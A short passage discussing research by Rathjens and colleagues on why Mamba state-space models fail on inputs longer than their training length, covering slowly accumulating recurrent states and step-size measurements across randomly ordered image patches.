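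Rathjens and colleagues review several possible causes of the collapse: a memory span tied to the training length, step sizes that add up to unfamiliar totals, and recurrent states that the model never met in training. Slow clocks would fit the last explanation. A cell with a multiplier of 0.999 reaches at most 0.64 in a model trained on 1,024 tokens, but 0.98 after 4,096, a value that later layers never received in training. Any other slowly accumulating quantity would have the same problem, so the collapse can't show that the model was using position. The errors in the move counters of very long random chess games are equally ambiguous.

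Rathjens and colleagues' measurements of the step sizes could provide a cleaner test. They averaged the step sizes over many images for each of the first 128 tokens. In the unmodified Mamba, the curve was nearly the same for short and long inputs, as it must be in any model where later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. Comparing early and late tokens on the same curve is more informative. Because the patches come in random order, the average step size in the first block has to stay constant across tokens. In higher blocks, it can drift only if the vectors from lower blocks reflect how many patches the model has already processed.
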